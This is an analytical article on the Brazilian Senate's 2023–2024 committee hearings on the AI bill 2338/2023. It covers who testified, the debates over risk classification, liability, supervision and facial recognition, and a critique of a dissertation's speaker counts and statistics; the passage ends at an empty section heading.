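# Public hearings of the Brazilian Senate's temporary committee on artificial intelligence, 2023–2024

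## The committee, the bill and the series of hearings

Between October 2023 and September 2024, a temporary committee of Brazil's Federal Senate held fourteen public hearings on how the country should regulate artificial intelligence. The Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (CTIA, from its Portuguese initials) worked mainly on Bill 2338/2023, a proposed general law on AI. Professors, companies, trade associations, regulators, campaigners and a few well-known musicians testified before the senators who were rewriting the bill. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

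### From the jurists' draft to Bill 2338

In 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists, known as CJSUBIA, to combine several existing AI bills into one text. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. One of those bills, Bill 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber of Deputies. It had ten articles and left regulation to the existing sector agencies. The jurists held their own hearings, took contributions from many sectors and delivered a much longer draft in December 2022. Pacheco used most of it for Bill 2338/2023.

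In *Parecer*, his rapporteur's report to the CTIA, Senator Eduardo Gomes (2024) writes that the bill as introduced had 45 articles in nine chapters and was built around classifying AI systems by risk. A preliminary assessment would determine each system's tier. The bill prohibited excessive-risk systems or allowed them only under listed exceptions. *A Construção da Governança Algorítmica no Brasil*, a University of Brasília master's dissertation by Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes (2026), compares the jurists' draft with later texts. According to her, the draft's top tier covered social scoring, systems that induce harmful behaviour and continuous remote biometric identification.

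High-risk systems are allowed but subject to extra duties. The most demanding is the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the dangers a system poses to people's rights and the measures against those dangers. Its conclusions are made public, except for trade secrets.

Under the bill, people affected by an AI system would have the right to ask for an explanation of a decision that has legal effects or significantly affects their interests. The answer would be due within fifteen days, extendable once. They could also contest the decision and ask for human review. If a system was rated high risk or above, its supplier or operator would have to pay for any damage it caused, regardless of fault. For other systems, the law would presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. A "competent authority", which the bill did not name, would receive reports of serious incidents,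 impose sanctions and keep a public database of high-risk systems.

### The committee and its procedure

Pacheco also proposed the committee that would examine the bill. The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August 2023, through Request 722/2023, and gave it 120 days, but it was still holding hearings more than a year later. It had thirteen full members and thirteen alternates. Two days after its creation, the members elected Carlos Viana (Podemos, Minas Gerais) as chair and Marcos Pontes (PL, São Paulo) as vice-chair, and Viana named Eduardo Gomes (PL, Tocantins) rapporteur, according to the membership record, Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, proposed an amendment that would have replaced the whole bill with a text of 22 articles. By June 2024 the committee was considering ten bills, including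 proposals on the use of dead people's voices and images and on AI in medicine and the courts.

A hearing begins with a senator's request, which sets the themes and the guests. The committee's staff then publish an agenda showing who has confirmed, but the people listed do not always attend. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 9ª Reunião* (2023), for the meeting of 24 October, lists one law professor as "awaiting confirmation", and he does not appear in the dissertation's list of speakers. The heads of the telecommunications agency and the data protection authority (ANPD) each sent a substitute that day. Guests attend in person or by video, the Senate broadcasts the session live, and members of the public send comments through its e-Cidadania website or a free telephone line.

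In the verbatim record of 3 July 2024, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), Viana gives each guest ten minutes, with a bell one minute before the end and another at fifteen seconds. He warns that every committee must stop when voting business opens on the Senate floor, usually between 4.15 and 4.30 in the afternoon. The session was scheduled to start at two, with eleven guests. Their statements alone would fill 110 minutes, leaving between 25 and 40 for the chair, the rapporteur, the other senators and any questions from the public. Viana told one speaker that aides were noting down every suggestion for later assessment. With so little time for discussion, these notes probably mattered more than any exchange in the room.

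### Themes and calendar

Eduardo Gomes's Request 4/2023 supplied the legal and political programme for the 2023 hearings. It had seven themes:

1. The jurists' final report, with Cueva, Mendes and other members as witnesses.
2. General aspects of AI: definitions, fundamental rights and the reasons for regulating, along with the types of system and their uses.
3. Regulatory approaches in Brazil and abroad, including central or sector-based supervision, sanctions and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules).
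4. Impacts on innovation, competitiveness, research, education and jobs.
5. Central aspects of regulation, such as risk tiers, liability, human oversight and data protection.
6. Elections and the spread of information.
7. Cybercrime and criminal justice.

Pontes's Request 3/2023 ran alongside it and grouped hearings by sector of use instead of by legal question. In 2024, Pontes's Request 2/2024 led to the last four hearings. Pontes had wanted five hearings before the summer vote, but Viana had cut them to three.

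The calendar below combines the dissertation's timeline with the committee's papers. The 2023 papers include the agenda already mentioned and Senado Federal's *Pauta da 11ª Reunião* (2023). The 2024 papers are the result sheets from Senado Federal's *Resultado da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) to its *Resultado da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The date of 19 October comes from LGPD Brasil's *Audiência pública destaca regulação da IA*, a report published on a data protection website.

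| Meeting | Date | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 17 October 2023 | Legal treatment of AI, with Mendes among the speakers |
| 6th, 7th, 8th | Between 17 and 24 October 2023, one of them on the 19th | Themes from Requests 3/2023 and 4/2023 |
| 9th | 24 October 2023 | Regulatory approaches in Brazil and abroad |
| 10th | 25 October 2023 | Themes from Requests 3/2023 and 4/2023 |
| 11th | 26 October 2023 | Central aspects of regulation |
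| 12th, 13th | Between 26 October and 1 November 2023 | Themes from Requests 3/2023 and 4/2023 |
| 14th | 1 November 2023 | Themes from Requests 3/2023 and 4/2023 |
| 17th | 1 July 2024 | Categorisation of risk |
| 18th | 2 July 2024 | The bill as a whole |
| 19th | 3 July 2024 | Governance, high-risk duties and algorithmic impact assessment |
| 22nd | 4 September 2024 | Self-regulation and good practices |

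The hearings total fourteen. The numbering has gaps because the CTIA also met for ordinary business. At the 20th meeting, on 4 July 2024, senators received time to study the rapporteur's report, according to a point of order recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for 9 July. Ana Luíza Gomes also counts fourteen hearings, but her introduction places them all between August and November 2023, which her timeline contradicts.

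Viana gave a lower count, calling the hearing of 3 July 2024 the twelfth when it was the thirteenth by the Senate's numbering. He also said it would be the last, but another followed in September. It seems more likely that he made a slip than that he counted differently, since in the same speech he said there were nine guests that day after reading out eleven names. Senators generally used these numbers loosely. A day earlier, Eduardo Gomes had spoken of "hundreds" of public hearings, including those of the jurists' commission and other debates.

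Some of that wider activity gets confused with the committee's fourteen meetings, none of which was a seminar. Viana chaired a debate on AI and the bill on 11 June 2024, but Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for that date lists it as a thematic session of the full Senate. The regional and international seminars from 10 October 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) mentions in its study of the Chamber of Deputies' AI committee, were part of the bill's later passage through the lower house.

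### Who spoke

Ana Luíza Gomes's dissertation is the only full census of the speakers. She counts 104 people, 89 of them external guests, and finds that women made up 26.9%. She classes five speakers, or 4.8%, as coming from outside the technical, political and business elite: Time'i Awaete-Assurini of the indigenous Janeraka Institute, the Black activist Nina da Hora, a lawyer for the trade union federation CUT, and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. She concludes from this that the eventual law would have a deficit of democratic legitimacy.

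Her totals differ slightly from the list of names in her appendix. The list has fourteen legislators and 90 other speakers, where she reports 89 others, and 30 recognisably female names, where she counts 28. Only one of the fourteen legislators is a woman, which lowers the women's overall share; among the other 90 speakers, 29 are women, or 32%. Some speakers are missing from the list, including Courtney Lang, whom she quotes and who spoke for a technology industry council at the September hearing. Christina Aires Correa Lima de Siqueira Dias, a lawyer who took part in the hearing on self-regulation according to the Senado Federal minutes, is also missing.

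The dissertation's categories are a bigger problem. The largest, "civil society", has 43 people and includes the speakers for the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the telecoms association Conexis, the newspaper publishers and several software associations. The "entrepreneurs" category has six. A second classification separates out 22 "associations and sector organisations", but that group includes Febraban as well as a lawyers' institute and a writers' association. The finding that 47% of speakers came from the public sector has a similar weakness, because it counts senators and ministry officials together with anyone who teaches at a public university.

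Sorting the 90 non-legislators by the interest they spoke for gives a different picture:

| Interest | Speakers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business: companies, startups, trade and employers' associations | 24 | 26.7% |
| Universities and research institutes | 22 | 24.4% |
| Government, regulators, courts and prosecutors | 16 | 17.8% |
| Rights groups and policy institutes | 13 | 14.4% |
| Professional, medical and mixed-membership bodies | 9 | 10.0% |
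| Artists, writers, workers and indigenous people | 6 | 6.7% |

Some placements are arguable. The business row includes two people whom the dissertation classifies as public representatives, one speaking for the services-sector caucus in Congress and the other linked to Movimento Brasil Competitivo, a competitiveness lobby. Without them, business still has 22, or 23 if Lang is added. The sources also differ on the affiliation of Carlos Affonso de Souza, who counts as business either way. The Senate's agenda lists him as a consultant to the internet association Abranet, while the dissertation gives another technology association.

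Business was therefore the largest bloc, four times the size the "entrepreneurs" line suggests, but far from a majority. The dissertation's point about missing voices mostly holds after the re-sorting. Its count leaves out the heads of a dubbing artists' association and of the children's writers' association, who plainly spoke for creative workers. Adding them raises the count from five to seven out of 90, which is still very few, and a single trade union lawyer represented everyone whose job AI might change.

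### What the vocabulary shows

The dissertation also analyses what the speakers said, using the transcripts of all fourteen hearings, about 1.45 million characters. The program IRaMuTeQ cuts the text into segments, records which words occur in each, and splits the segments step by step into groups whose vocabularies differ as much as possible. Five classes came out. One, with words such as "systems", "risk" and "transparency", holds 33.1% of the corpus, and Ana Luíza Gomes labels it governance and risk. Another, with "technology", "global" and "startups", holds 35.5% and carries the label global context and innovation. The remaining 31.4% is thanks and courtesies, formal openings and colloquial talk. (The most frequent word of all is *gente*, at 2,029 occurrences. She takes it partly as a sign of speakers bringing AI closer to human reality, but *a gente* is also the everyday Brazilian way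 of saying "we".)

The shares of the two largest classes have a correlation of −0.743 across the fourteen hearings. She reads this as a "structural antagonism" between protecting rights and promoting innovation, with the committee taking a middle course between the two camps, and she argues that the process influenced the bill's text. The correlation is weak evidence for all these claims.

The five shares of each hearing must add up to 100%, so some negative correlation between classes is built in. If governance talk rises by ten points, the other four classes lose ten points between them, and the innovation class, as the largest, will usually lose the most. If there were no antagonism and segments fell into the classes at random at the corpus-wide rates, two classes with shares *p* and *q* would have an expected correlation of −√[*pq* / ((1−*p*)(1−*q*))], or about −0.52 for shares of 33.1%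 and 35.5%. Fourteen hearings are too few to distinguish this from the observed −0.743, which has a rough 95% interval of −0.91 to −0.35.

The correlation also depends heavily on one hearing, which scored 61.0% on governance and 4.9% on innovation. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.65. The underlying counts are small. That hearing's five percentages exactly match 25, 9, 1, 2 and 4 segments out of 41, and every other hearing's percentages also match whole numbers of segments. This implies a total of 619 segments, with between 25 and 63 per hearing. The dissertation describes segments of about forty words, but at that length they would cover only about a tenth of the transcripts. Either the segments were far longer or most of the speech was left out of the classification.

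Even a solid correlation could be explained by the themes of the hearings, which the senators' requests fixed in advance. A session on liability and risk tiers will produce more talk of risk than one on competitiveness, whoever is speaking. The method also puts each segment in a single class, so a passage about both concerns counts towards only one. Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the ANPD told the 7th meeting that the whole discussion was about balancing fundamental rights and innovation. The dissertation quotes him as evidence of the conflict, but he was describing a trade-off that a single speaker or law could try to make.

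## The hearings of October and November 2023

The committee held five hearings between 17 and 26 October on the first five themes of Eduardo Gomes's request, at which participants argued in general terms about what kind of law Brazil needed. In the same weeks it also heard from the academic, scientific and medical sectors, as Pontes mentioned on 24 October.

### The jurists defend their draft

The Senate titles its transcripts by meeting number. The transcript for 17 October, Senado Federal's *5ª* (2023), records five speakers, all members of the commission that wrote the draft. No critic spoke, and nobody responded when Eduardo Gomes invited comments at the end.

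Laura Schertel Mendes argued that the law had to let people learn the criteria behind an AI system's decision and get mistakes corrected. AI systems learn from data that people produce, she said, and those data are often wrong, out of date or skewed. She cited an Amazon recruitment tool that discriminated against women because the company had mostly hired men for certain jobs. In a country with structural racism, she said, such tools could make existing discrimination worse.

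Her most striking evidence was her claim, credited to a survey by Pablo Nunes, that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black. She did not say how many arrests the survey covered, over what period, or how it recorded race. As she stated it, the figure describes whom the police arrested, not how often the software picked out the wrong person. Software that misidentifies Black faces could produce such a share, but so could the make-up of the police's wanted lists or the choice of neighbourhoods for the cameras. More accurate software would fix only the first. The word she used, *negros*, usually covers both black and mixed-race Brazilians, who are a little over half the population, so 90% would still be a large over-representation.

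On 26 October, Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law, described one possible reason why image-recognition systems misidentify Black people. She said that developers had trained many of these systems mainly on pictures of white Western men, and that the systems then failed to recognise Black people as people or mistook one person for another (Senado Federal, *11ª*, 2023).

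Two of the jurists answered critics who wanted a law containing only principles. Fabricio da Mota Alves, of the National Data Protection Council, considered the need for regulation settled, since the Chamber of Deputies had already passed Bill 21/2020. He pointed out that the new draft also contained principles. He said Brazilian courts sometimes read even clear provisions in unexpected ways, and a vague law would leave them dangerously free to interpret it. Bruno Bioni, founder of Data Privacy Brasil, argued that a ban on discrimination would achieve nothing unless people also had rights to transparency and explanation, and companies had to assess their systems' impact.

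Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, was less satisfied with the draft. He thought neither the older bill nor the new one removed the real obstacles to investment. Their supporters disagreed over whether the new bill's detail or the older bill's vagueness would put investors off. Maranhão wanted more flexible public procurement, public science funds for computing power and datasets, and easier cooperation between universities and industry. The commission had considered such rules and left them out.

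Eduardo Gomes complained that he had heard plenty of warnings since the jurists finished their work, but nobody had proposed a specific change to him. He said one critic, whom he did not name, had spent five minutes objecting to the report but could not say what the solution was. He asked future witnesses to be precise.

### What the law would cover

At the hearing of 19 October, Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the ANPD explained how he would balance rights and innovation in practice (Senado Federal, *7ª*, 2023). He said that many of the bill's high-risk uses, such as hiring, border control and health care, involve personal data, so the general data protection law (LGPD) already applies to them. He wanted the two laws to fit together and the ANPD to have the central role in supervising AI. To support innovation, he offered a regulatory sandbox, which would probably start with generative AI. The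 ANPD was consulting the public on it until 1 November.

Gustavo Zaniboni, of the data governance association govDados, attacked the bill's definition of AI. He described three programs that screen job applicants:

- The first searches each CV for keywords and contains no AI.
- The second uses AI to interpret the CV but decides by adding up a score.
- The third leaves the decision itself to a trained model.

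All three methods have the same effect on the applicant, yet a company could escape the law by choosing the crudest one. Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, data protection officer at the national mint, made a similar point on 24 October. He said an employer can program an explicit rule against hiring Black people or women of childbearing age, and a law about machine learning would not cover it.

André Lucas Fernandes of IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife, said that scientists may disagree about what AI is, but a legal definition only has to be workable. His argument addresses the philosophical problem but doesn't close Zaniboni's loophole. Discrimination law might still apply to the employer using the keyword search, but the applicant would not have the bill's specific rights.

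Zaniboni also objected to fixed risk labels. He and Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society wanted the level of risk to depend on how a system was used. The bill treated biometric identification as high risk whether it was used to unlock a phone, which is harmless, or to track people across a city. Malerbi said that an app that misjudges the nutrients in a plate of food does less damage than one that misses an eye disease leading to blindness.

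Zaniboni showed a small neural network that read handwritten digits correctly 97.7% of the time, and said he could not explain why it had misread one particular six. He argued that if developers could explain every output, they would write an ordinary program instead. He proposed copying aviation, where regulators inspect the development process and investigate crashes to improve it. Demi Getschko, head of the internet body NIC.br, agreed on 25 October that learning systems change in ways their makers cannot trace.

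This shows that a developer may be unable to reconstruct a model's internal steps, but a bank may still be able to tell a rejected customer something useful. Zaniboni accepted that companies could explain how the whole system works and open it to audit, and much of what Mendes wanted depends on that kind of information.

Trade secrets were a separate obstacle. On 25 October, Caroline Tauk, a federal judge, proposed a compromise in which companies would disclose the minimum that people need to defend their rights, and officials who saw confidential code would have to keep it secret. A company claiming secrecy would have to prove that it had protected the information.

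### One regulator or many

The most direct clash between public bodies came on 24 October. Miriam Wimmer, a director of the ANPD, presented the agency's proposal for supervising AI (Senado Federal, *9ª*, 2023). The government would set policy, including the national AI strategy. A central authority would interpret and apply the law, a permanent forum would bring in the sector regulators, and an advisory council would represent society. Wimmer said it was a mistake to choose between central and decentralised supervision, because no new body could replace the sector agencies' expertise. The ANPD considered itself able to serve as the central authority, provided it gained the independence that other agencies have.

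Ferreira doubted that this would prevent overlap. He argued that a single AI product can pass through several companies and fall under several regulators, and that a central body would add another regulator. He also thought that coordination on this scale was political work for Congress and the government, which have a democratic mandate, and that regulators should stick to technical questions.

Abraão Balbino, executive superintendent of the telecoms agency Anatel, said the agency had needed much of its 25 years to build up staff, habits and technical skill. He warned that a new regulator might need five or ten years before it could apply its rules properly. He expected that some AI systems would need certification, as medicines do, but said nobody yet knew which ones. He argued that this should be settled before a certifier was chosen.

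Loren Spíndola, who led the AI working group of the software association Abes, said that existing consumer, civil, criminal and data protection law already covered people harmed by AI. She claimed that Brazil would not have ChatGPT if the bill had been in force, and that the product did not exist when the bill was proposed. She was wrong about the dates, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the jurists delivered their draft. She did not name the provision that would have blocked it. Wimmer replied that a sandbox is meant for such cases. Spíndola congratulated her on the idea, which was one of the few points on which the two sides plainly agreed.

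Hélio Moraes of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce recommended following Canada's order of events, with research funding first and a general law later. He contrasted this with the European approach, which he said went industry by industry. At the same hearing, Susana Aires de Sousa, a law professor at Coimbra, gave a different and accurate description of the European proposal as one regulation for all member states, with duties that depend on risk.

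Sanctions were on the agenda but came up only in passing. Wimmer mentioned that the central authority under the data protection law imposes them, and Borges de Carvalho had said five days earlier that the penalties in the two texts were very similar.

Pontes, who chaired the session, leaned towards the sector agencies. The next day he called a single regulator for every sector practically unworkable. He suggested that each agency set up its own AI division and that these divisions form a council. This council looks much like Wimmer's forum, but the two proposals differ on who decides when two agencies interpret the law differently. Wimmer would leave the decision to a central authority, while Pontes would let each sector write its own rules and have the council consider how the law applied. Institutional interest also played a part, since the ANPD was asking for new powers and Anatel was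 defending the value of established agencies.

### Jobs, competitiveness and the courts

On 25 October the agenda included AI's effects on the labour market. The transcript, Senado Federal's *10ª* (2023), lists eight invited speakers, none representing workers. Alisson Possa, speaking for the services-sector caucus in Congress, cited OECD research suggesting that people who can use AI become more productive while others struggle with the change. He wanted the bill to require the government to run training policies. André Queiroz de Andrade, whose company develops AI, said that none of the large firms he had advised had made mass layoffs because of it. His clients are a small and selected group, so their experience is weak evidence about the wider economy.

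Affonso Nina, head of the technology association Brasscom, repeatedly compared the bill to a handbrake. His association expected about R$70 billion of investment in AI in Brazil between 2023 and 2026, and estimated that the country needed to train at least 20,000 people in AI each year. He gave the examples of hospitals that detect cancer with AI and small farmers who use it to price their produce. The health agency Anvisa could already regulate a drug that a company developed with AI. He said Brazil had missed earlier waves of technology and could catch up on this one. His figures support the claim that the opportunity is large, but they do not measure how much investment the bill would have prevented.

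On 19 October André de Carvalho, speaking for the Brazilian Computer Society, presented an international index that ranked Brazil 35th in AI overall and 21st for talent. He feared that the country would end up with excellent regulation but no important role in the technology. Nina da Hora, a computer scientist who runs the Instituto da Hora, said the idea that regulation would paralyse research was disinformation.

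Tauk reported on the courts, which were using 64 AI systems. Most sorted and grouped cases or checked whether a deadline had expired. She said that research at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private university, had found poor transparency but no algorithmic discrimination. The poor transparency weakens the second finding, because outsiders cannot easily rule out bias in a system they cannot inspect. However, serious bias is less likely in the simple tasks she described than in a program that recommends verdicts.

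Time'i Awaete-Assurini, president of the Janeraka Institute, spoke by video in what he described as a foreign language. He linked new technology to mining and deforestation on indigenous land. He said his region was already heavily monitored, but that this had not given his people any autonomy. He asked for training and for tools that would serve communities instead of companies. Pontes replied with examples of useful technology in the Amazon, including a reserve where cameras, microphones and AI watch for intruders around the clock. Such a system might help against illegal loggers, but his answer did not address who controls the monitoring.

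### Liability and human review

Witnesses disagreed over whether the bill's liability rules were too strict or too lenient. Ferreira thought them too strict, especially in medicine. A drug company is not liable for a known side effect that it discloses, provided the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the bill, he argued, the supplier of a diagnostic system could be liable for every wrong prediction, even if the system outperformed doctors. He added that existing law already made the state and companies selling to consumers liable without fault, so the new burden would fall on others, such as a tiny firm selling biometric software to a large one.

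Fernandes considered liability without fault the right rule but worried that the exceptions in the next article could make it worthless in practice. He, Ferreira and Zaniboni agreed that the bill was flawed in dividing responsibility between a supplier and an operator, because one company may train a general model, another adapt it and a third build the product.

Luciano Vieira de Araújo, a professor at the University of São Paulo, described his group's free course on public procurement law, which had more than 25,000 people enrolled. The group was working on AI that would adapt the lessons to each student's level. Because the bill listed education as high risk, he feared that the volunteers behind the course would face liability without fault and give up.

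He was also sceptical of human review because qualified reviewers are scarce, get tired, have biases of their own and cannot check millions of decisions. He thought a rule requiring human review might create a false sense of safety. Pontes disagreed, although he wanted a light law. He said on 19 October that AI must not make decisions that affect people's lives without a human involved. Pontes, a former pilot, later conceded that automation makes people complacent. His remedy was training, because a pilot must be ready to take over from the autopilot within seconds.

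### Elections, fraud and policing

Elections and crime were the last two themes in Eduardo Gomes's request, but witnesses raised both in the earlier sessions. Mendes warned that generative AI could spread disinformation before the 2024 municipal elections. Balbino agreed that the danger was real but thought existing institutions should handle it, since a new body could not be ready within a year.

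Speakers did not agree on a technical remedy. Marcelo Finger, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, wanted AI companies to put more effort into watermarks, hidden marks that show where an image or video came from. Zaniboni said watermarks would not solve the problem. He said criminals were already imitating a child's voice to ask a mother for money, and he did not think regulating AI would stop them.

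On 24 October, Aires de Sousa, who teaches criminal law, raised a different danger, that of systems that predict where a crime will happen and who will commit it. She considered their risks too serious to ignore. She was replying to colleagues who wanted less talk of risk and more of AI for good. She argued that saying AI is only good lets people avoid responsibility for how they use it.

### Detailed rights or general principles

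On 26 October, Mattiuzzo described the main disagreement. One side wanted a law that set out general principles for the time being, because Brazil had no well-developed AI strategy that specific rules could support. The other side wanted the law to include rights for the people affected and duties for companies from the start, so that the rules would guide how the technology developed.

Pontes put the case for principles most often. He warned that a restrictive law could be out of date the day after publication. He compared AI to an unfamiliar plant that might bear many kinds of fruit, and said that a fence around it could stop the good ones from growing. Ferreira argued more practically that technical rules written into a statute might stop making sense before it took effect, and that Congress would have to pass another law to change them. Sector regulators, Ferreira said, could update their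 rules much faster and write different ones for cars and for credit scores.

Bioni had already partly replied on 17 October, pointing out that the bill let the future authority reclassify risks after consulting companies, civil society and academics, so the bill's risk lists could change without a new law. Fernandes added that clear rules give companies more stability than a legal vacuum does.

Both sides had a point, about different parts of the bill. A right to know that a machine made a decision, or to contest it, does not depend on how the machine works, so it should not become outdated quickly. The division between suppliers and operators was already causing problems in October 2023, when even Fernandes, who wanted binding duties, called for a finer division. The sectoral approach also had a gap, because its advocates on 24 and 25 October could point to Anvisa for medicines, but none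 said which agency would supervise hiring software.

Some speakers who favoured principles also wanted the law to impose duties. Ana Amelia Menna Barreto, of the Brazilian Bar Institute (IAB), supported "regulated self-regulation", in which companies write their own procedures within legal limits. She also wanted audits, risk management and rules on responsibility. Patrícia Peck of the iStart Institute wanted the law to cover only the essentials, among which she included obligations built into products at the factory. An AI system would have to identify itself as artificial, and a self-driving car would have to be programmed with the traffic code.

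Mattiuzzo's own, narrower criticism was that the bill varied companies' duties with the level of risk but gave people the same rights against every system, with no guidance on how to adapt them. The right to contest a decision was limited to decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects, but that limit depended on what happened to the person, while companies' duties depended on the system's risk tier. The bill did not explain how the two tests should work together.

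## The 2024 draft and the hearings of July and September 2024

The committee held no hearings for eight months after 1 November 2023. On 24 April 2024 Eduardo Gomes published a preliminary substitute text, a full rewrite of the bill, and took written comments until 8 May, receiving more than 2,000 pages. On 17 May the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) complained in its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) that the Senate had not yet published any of the comments, and asked for their full release.

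Some contributors published their comments online. Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), a submission from 24 business organisations in more than ten sectors, called for caution and debate. The consumer institute Idec (2024) sent its comments on the last day. But at the time of the complaint, nobody outside the Senate could compare the full set of comments with what the rapporteur did next.

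### Five hearings or three

Gomes presented a further version on 18 June. The same day, the committee decided on Pontes's request for more hearings (Request 2/2024, in Senado Federal, 2024). On 1 July, Pontes said he wanted the public to discuss the new text again because it differed from the original bill, from his own amendment and from Bill 21/2020 (Senado Federal, *17ª*, 2024). He saw no need to hurry, since Brazil could watch other countries and avoid their mistakes. Viana had asked him to accept three hearings instead of five to speed things up, and a vote was possible that week.

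Viana gave his account two days later, in Senado Federal's *19ª* (2024). He said the two senators had agreed to fit every guest from the five hearings into three, and that the committee had dropped no speaker, for or against the bill. It had also accepted every name suggested later. All eleven guests spoke that afternoon, but Viana closed the session without asking the questions that four members of the public had sent in. On 1 July, Pontes had read out twelve questions and comments and given the remaining speakers three minutes each to respond.

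Gomes was impatient with complaints about access. He said, without giving figures, that no other bill in his five years in the Senate had had nearly as many public hearings, and that anyone who felt left out could still come to him before the vote. The day before, in Senado Federal's *18ª* (2024), Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian bar association (OAB) had put the total at more than 26 hearings and 120 speakers. That total presumably includes the jurists' hearings of 2022, because the committee had held fewer than half that many hearings.

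The number of hearings is also a poor guide to who was allowed to speak. On 2 July Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, and Bianca Berti of the watchdog Transparência Brasil both thanked Senator Alessandro Vieira for securing their places. The seven speakers on 1 July had all found the draft too strict or too detailed. Pontes called their views almost unanimous and said that in Gomes's place he would adjust the text accordingly. Their agreement was weak evidence of what the wider public thought, because the seven included no artist, trade unionist or digital rights campaigner.

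Pontes also acknowledged a press report that the committee had given some speakers the wrong post or type of organisation. He did not name the outlet or the speakers, said such mix-ups happened, and asked the guests to state their own affiliations. Shortly after the session, the Federal Senate corrected the post given for one guest, Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes of the industry confederation CNI. Pontes correctly introduced Ana Bialer as a member of the National Data Protection Council and a consultant to Movimento Brasil Competitivo, but she had to explain that she was there to give the private sector's view, not the council's.

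### Sorting systems by risk

The hearing of 1 July dealt with the rules for classifying systems. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the legal AI start-up Talisman, objected that every system, even a model that tells cats from dogs, would need a preliminary assessment. He also called the duties on high-risk models a kind of prior censorship. Breaching those duties could bring a fine of R$50 million or 2% of revenue. Guedes replied the next day that the preliminary assessment only establishes which duties apply and does not stop anyone from developing or using a system. Her description was accurate, but the developer of a model that tells cats from dogs would still have to carry out the assessment.

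Bialer more specifically criticized how the draft classified high-risk uses. The European Union's AI Act has a closed list of these uses but exempts systems that perform a merely procedural task, improve work a person has already done, detect patterns in decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work. The Brazilian list was open, so the SIA, the proposed system joining a central authority with the sector regulators, could add new uses to it. A company could ask the regulators to take its system off the list, but the draft gave them no criteria for deciding. Bialer thought this mattered especially in the courts, where AI could help with the huge number of cases. She welcomed one change, which required regulators to consider both the probability and the severity of harm before adding a use.

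Marcelo Almeida of Abes wanted to start again from Bill 21/2020 and Pontes's amendment. Rafael de Paula Souza, whose company Ubots makes customer service software, also preferred the amendment. He compared AI to the electric motor, which can power a car, a hair dryer or a military drone, and said the law should regulate AI's uses. The draft's high-risk list mostly named uses, but some of its wording could cover more than intended. Felipe França of Conselho Digital, which represents internet platforms, thought a clause on biometric systems that recognise emotions might also cover face filters on social media.

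### Cameras in schools, shops and stadiums

The lawyer Patricia Peck discussed in detail the draft's ban on systems that identify people remotely and in real time, by their faces or other biometric data, in places open to the public. The draft allowed several exceptions, all essentially for public security. But schools, shops, shopping centres, bank branches and stadiums also use such systems, and Peck could not see how the draft would allow them to do so.

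The high-risk list did not solve the problem, because its wording referred to confirming a particular user's identity. That might cover a face check at a stadium gate, but not cameras that watch the crowd inside for people who may be a danger to others. Peck wanted the law either to set general risk criteria without naming technologies, or to add exceptions for private security, the performance of contracts and the protection of vulnerable people.

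Her example exposed a gap, though some of her cases were clearer than others. A shopping centre is open to the public, so the ban would probably apply to it. It is harder to say whether the ban would cover a school. She also mentioned drones that guard the edges of farms, but private farms are not normally open to the public.

Guedes and Berti instead wanted fewer exceptions in the same clause. Guedes asked the senators to delete those for public security and criminal justice, arguing that the technology worked badly, wasted public money and reinforced discrimination against Black people and residents of poor outlying districts. Berti also wanted a ban on facial recognition for public security. Accepting both Peck's exceptions and these deletions would have let shops, but not the police, use live facial recognition.

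### The professor's technical objections

Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, thought the text had improved greatly since October. He thanked Gomes for treating research and development separately from commercial operation, and for creating a committee of AI experts and scientists. But he doubted that developers could comply with several of the remaining rules.

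One article required developers to give a guarantee of up to ten years. Meira Júnior asked which version it would cover, since some systems change every day. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of technology companies, described the same rule as a duty to keep documentation for ten years. Keeping documentation would be much easier than guaranteeing that an old system still works properly, so the different readings suggest that the article needed clearer wording.

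Meira Júnior also asked what skills and authority a person would need for "effective human supervision". He saw a similar difficulty with explanations, which the draft required to be sufficient, adequate and intelligible. An explanation that satisfies one user may not satisfy another, and both the users and the system keep changing. Explaining how a system works might also reveal personal data or intellectual property. He noticed that the draft protected intellectual property whenever it mentioned explainability, without settling what counted as intellectual property. He feared that monitoring a system could cost more than running it.

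Berti answered part of this by listing what an AI register should contain: the type of system and its purpose, the statistical model, the input data, the results, how far they influence a decision, and measures of accuracy. Most of these items describe the system as a whole, and even Zaniboni had accepted in October that companies could explain that. Berti wanted this information for every system the state uses and at least for high-risk private ones.

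In 2020, her organisation had surveyed AI tools in the public sector, mainly in the federal government. For 56% of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias during development and use, and 47% had no measure of effectiveness. The survey was four years old and relied on what public bodies disclosed, but better disclosure alone would not have helped if those bodies had not measured whether their tools worked.

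### The cost of compliance

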